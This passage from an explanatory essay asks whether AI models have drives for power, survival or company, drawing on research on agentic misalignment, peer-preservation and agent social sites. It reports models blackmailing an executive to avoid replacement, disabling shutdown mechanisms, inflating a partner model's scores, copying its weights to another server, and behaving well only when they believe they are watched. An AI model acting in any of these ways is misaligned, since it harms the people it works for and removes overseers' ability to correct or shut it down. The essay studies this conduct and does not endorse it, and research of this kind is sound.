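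Consistent choices also don't show that a model wants anything for itself. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and nothing happened as a result. A novelist who knew her heroine well could answer the same questions consistently on the heroine's behalf. Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores of different companies' models became more alike as the models grew more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training text is a major cause. If so, the models may have absorbed many of these preferences from the same human writing.

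### Models facing replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers put 16 models from several companies into situations where they might do harm to avoid replacement or reach a goal. In the best-known case, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of later work, the rate reached 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4. The researchers wanted a vivid case, and Willison (2026) quotes a member of the team as saying that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers.

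The models' written reasoning often suggests an instrumental motive for preserving themselves. In one version, the prompt gave the model the goal of serving American interests, and the model reasoned that it could not serve them after being shut down. The coffee robot likewise has reason to avoid being hit by a truck, because it could not then deliver the coffee. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that supports this reading. The research found that such behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without that language, models almost never schemed to preserve themselves.

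But some models in the 2025 tests turned to blackmail even when the replacement would pursue the same goal, so achieving that goal did not require their survival. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) offer an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* that also covers this case. They considered whether the company's later training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, and concluded that this training had mostly failed to prevent it. The safety training for Claude 4 consisted largely of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools to act with. When it was given control of an email account, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI like HAL would.

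The effect of the model's name is evidence for this explanation. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Changing the name should make little difference to a being that wants to survive for its own sake, but the effect makes sense if the model has learned that "Claude" is a well-behaved character and other AIs may not be. The name explains only part of the behavior, since the model still misbehaved at a high rate when the AI was called Claude.

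Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on made-up stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not mention blackmail or similar temptations, yet they reduced misbehaviour in the tests. One experiment cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by combining the stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

### Models that protect other models

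It is harder to explain why models protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models in a fictional company. One model had to assess another's work or manage the files that contained it, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the first model to prevent the shutdown. It was told only that the other model existed and how their past interactions had gone.

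All eight models sometimes protected a partner model. They raised its marks, disabled the shutdown mechanism, or copied its weights, the numbers that make up a model, to another server. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly partner in 99.7 per cent of trials. Models gave some protection even to uncooperative partners. They also protected themselves more when a partner was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials with a partner and 1 per cent without. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were shut down, its partner would "lose its partner".

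The models went against their instructions when they protected the other model, so obedience does not explain the behaviour. Protecting it also interfered with their assigned task, and the prompts did not stress the importance of completing that task, so the behaviour was not obviously a means to their assigned goal. The researchers do not know the cause. Fortune (2026) quotes them as suggesting that it might be a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". They also mention role-playing, patterns copied from human writing and a real desire to preserve others as possible explanations.

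*Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication that tested whether AI models protect each other out of solidarity. Results for five of the original models mostly matched the earlier pattern, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. With four models, the researchers also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose his job for a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, so they don't seem to be especially loyal to other AIs.

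A reluctance to harm colleagues fits these results better. Human writing and safety training both encourage this reluctance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 openly cited it. Rather than cheat, the model refused to carry out tasks that would shut down its partner, calling them unethical and saying the partner deserved a chance to appeal.

Models gave more protection to partners they had worked well with. They may have done so out of something like loyalty between friends, or for the same reason a fair-minded manager might hesitate to dismiss a reliable employee over one bad report, whether or not she enjoyed his company. Protecting a partner is also different from wanting to be with it. To test for an affiliation motive, researchers would have to check whether a model kept seeking its partner's company after the danger had passed.

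### Companions and communities of agents

Many people now talk to AI systems as friends or lovers. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent 368 messages to four models to test how they respond to a user's attachment. All four encouraged the bond much more often than they set limits on it. But the messages were about companionship, and developers train assistants to please users. A warm reply to an affectionate message may only reflect this training, so it does not show that the model desires affiliation.

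Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has more than two million member agents. They post, comment and vote on one another's contributions, and often write about "my human". People mostly just watch, so the site might seem a better place to look for a desire for company, but *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the question of whether the agents are socializing or only imitating social activity.

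*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. They responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of the communities they posted in and enforced those norms on others. But they showed little emotional give and take and rarely had real dialogue. Their behavior resembles that of the business person who joined the trade association to make contacts, although the agents were not seeking sales.

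People signed the agents up for the site, and many had instructions to check it every few hours, so the number of agents there is not evidence that they wanted company. To show that it wanted company, an agent would have to return after its owner had removed that instruction and given it another task.

### Whether these tendencies grow with capability

On the whole, more capable models don't show a stronger desire for power or company, which they should if intelligence itself produced such desires. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preference for non-coercive power stayed about the same as capability increased, and their preference for coercive power fell. In the attachment study, the six models that seemed anxious about rejection included several of the oldest, such as GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3. In the replication of the peer-protection experiments, which used five sizes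 of Qwen 3.5 from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, larger versions mostly protected their partners less.

In one contrary result, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own preferences. Bostrom lists keeping one's present goals as a useful means, so this opposition could be an early sign of instrumental reasoning. It could also follow from having clearer preferences, since a model that barely prefers one outcome to another has little reason to oppose reversing that preference.

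Some kinds of training reduce misbehaviour much more than others. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations like those in the tests, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour just as much and also improved behaviour in other tests. Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation.

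Claude models became much more capable over the same period, so greater capability does not inevitably bring more blackmail. Capability might still make blackmail more likely, with better training more than offsetting the effect. A cleaner test would compare models of different sizes trained on text containing no ambition or loneliness, but excluding writing that contains them would leave very little history or fiction.

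Training may also change how a tendency appears without removing it. The replication followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of its later training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but the model became less likely to copy its partner's weights and more likely to behave well only when it thought somebody was watching. This evidence comes from a single small model, and the researchers could not test it before the later training began because it could not yet use tools.

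Models also often identify a scenario as a possible test. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was probably a test. A model may therefore score well because it has recognised the test. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* lists this as one possible reason larger models protected their partners less. Dzega and colleagues likewise suspect that models avoided aggression in their picture stories because they could detect which answers would look good.

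This makes low rates of power-seeking less reassuring, but they still aren't evidence of a hidden desire for power. A model might behave better in a test because it wants to avoid detection, or because it has learned that an assistant in a test gives careful answers.

### Designing a mind without drives, or with chosen ones

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In 2025 they disagreed about what, if anything, an advanced AI should want, but all three assumed that its designers could choose.

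Bengio would prefer an AI that wants nothing, and in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for the evidence, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would treat human writing as evidence about the people who wrote it. After reading many speeches by characters who dread being switched off, it should be able to estimate how likely a person is to feel that way without speaking as such a character. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI could, in principle, predict human motives without acting them out.

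The paper describes a plan rather than a finished system, so it cannot yet serve as an example of a highly intelligent mind without desires. Bengio and his colleagues also recognise a weakness in the plan. Someone could repeatedly ask the system which action would be most likely to make him rich and carry out each answer. The person and the machine together would then pursue a goal, even though the machine alone wanted nothing. Bengio's team would rather use the system to check other AI systems, by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

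Hinton thinks people will build agents anyway. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any intelligent agent would soon acquire the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control, and that people could not keep a much cleverer system submissive. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. He therefore suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than them. He admitted that he did not know how to do this.

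His proposal accepts that agents will want power as a means, and adds a desire, held as an end in itself, to govern how they use it. This maternal care is closer to niceness than to a need for company. But it might not leave people in charge. Mothers overrule their babies for the babies' own good, and Winter's scoring rules for picture stories count unsolicited help as a sign of the power motive. Adults might not welcome such care from an AI.

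LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what LeCun had recommended for years. He would design AI systems so that they could act only to achieve the objectives people gave them, within built-in limits. These would include obedience to people, empathy, and many simpler limits, such as not running people over. He compared them to the instincts evolution built into animals. His proposal is consistent with his and Zador's argument that intelligence does not generate a drive to dominate, since designers who could omit that drive could also add others.

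Present language models have no separate part where designers can write such instincts. Their dispositions come from the text they learn from and from later training. Kutasov and colleagues got some of their best results from stories and ethical advice, but they warn that their tests cover only a limited range of situations and that their methods may work less well on more capable models.
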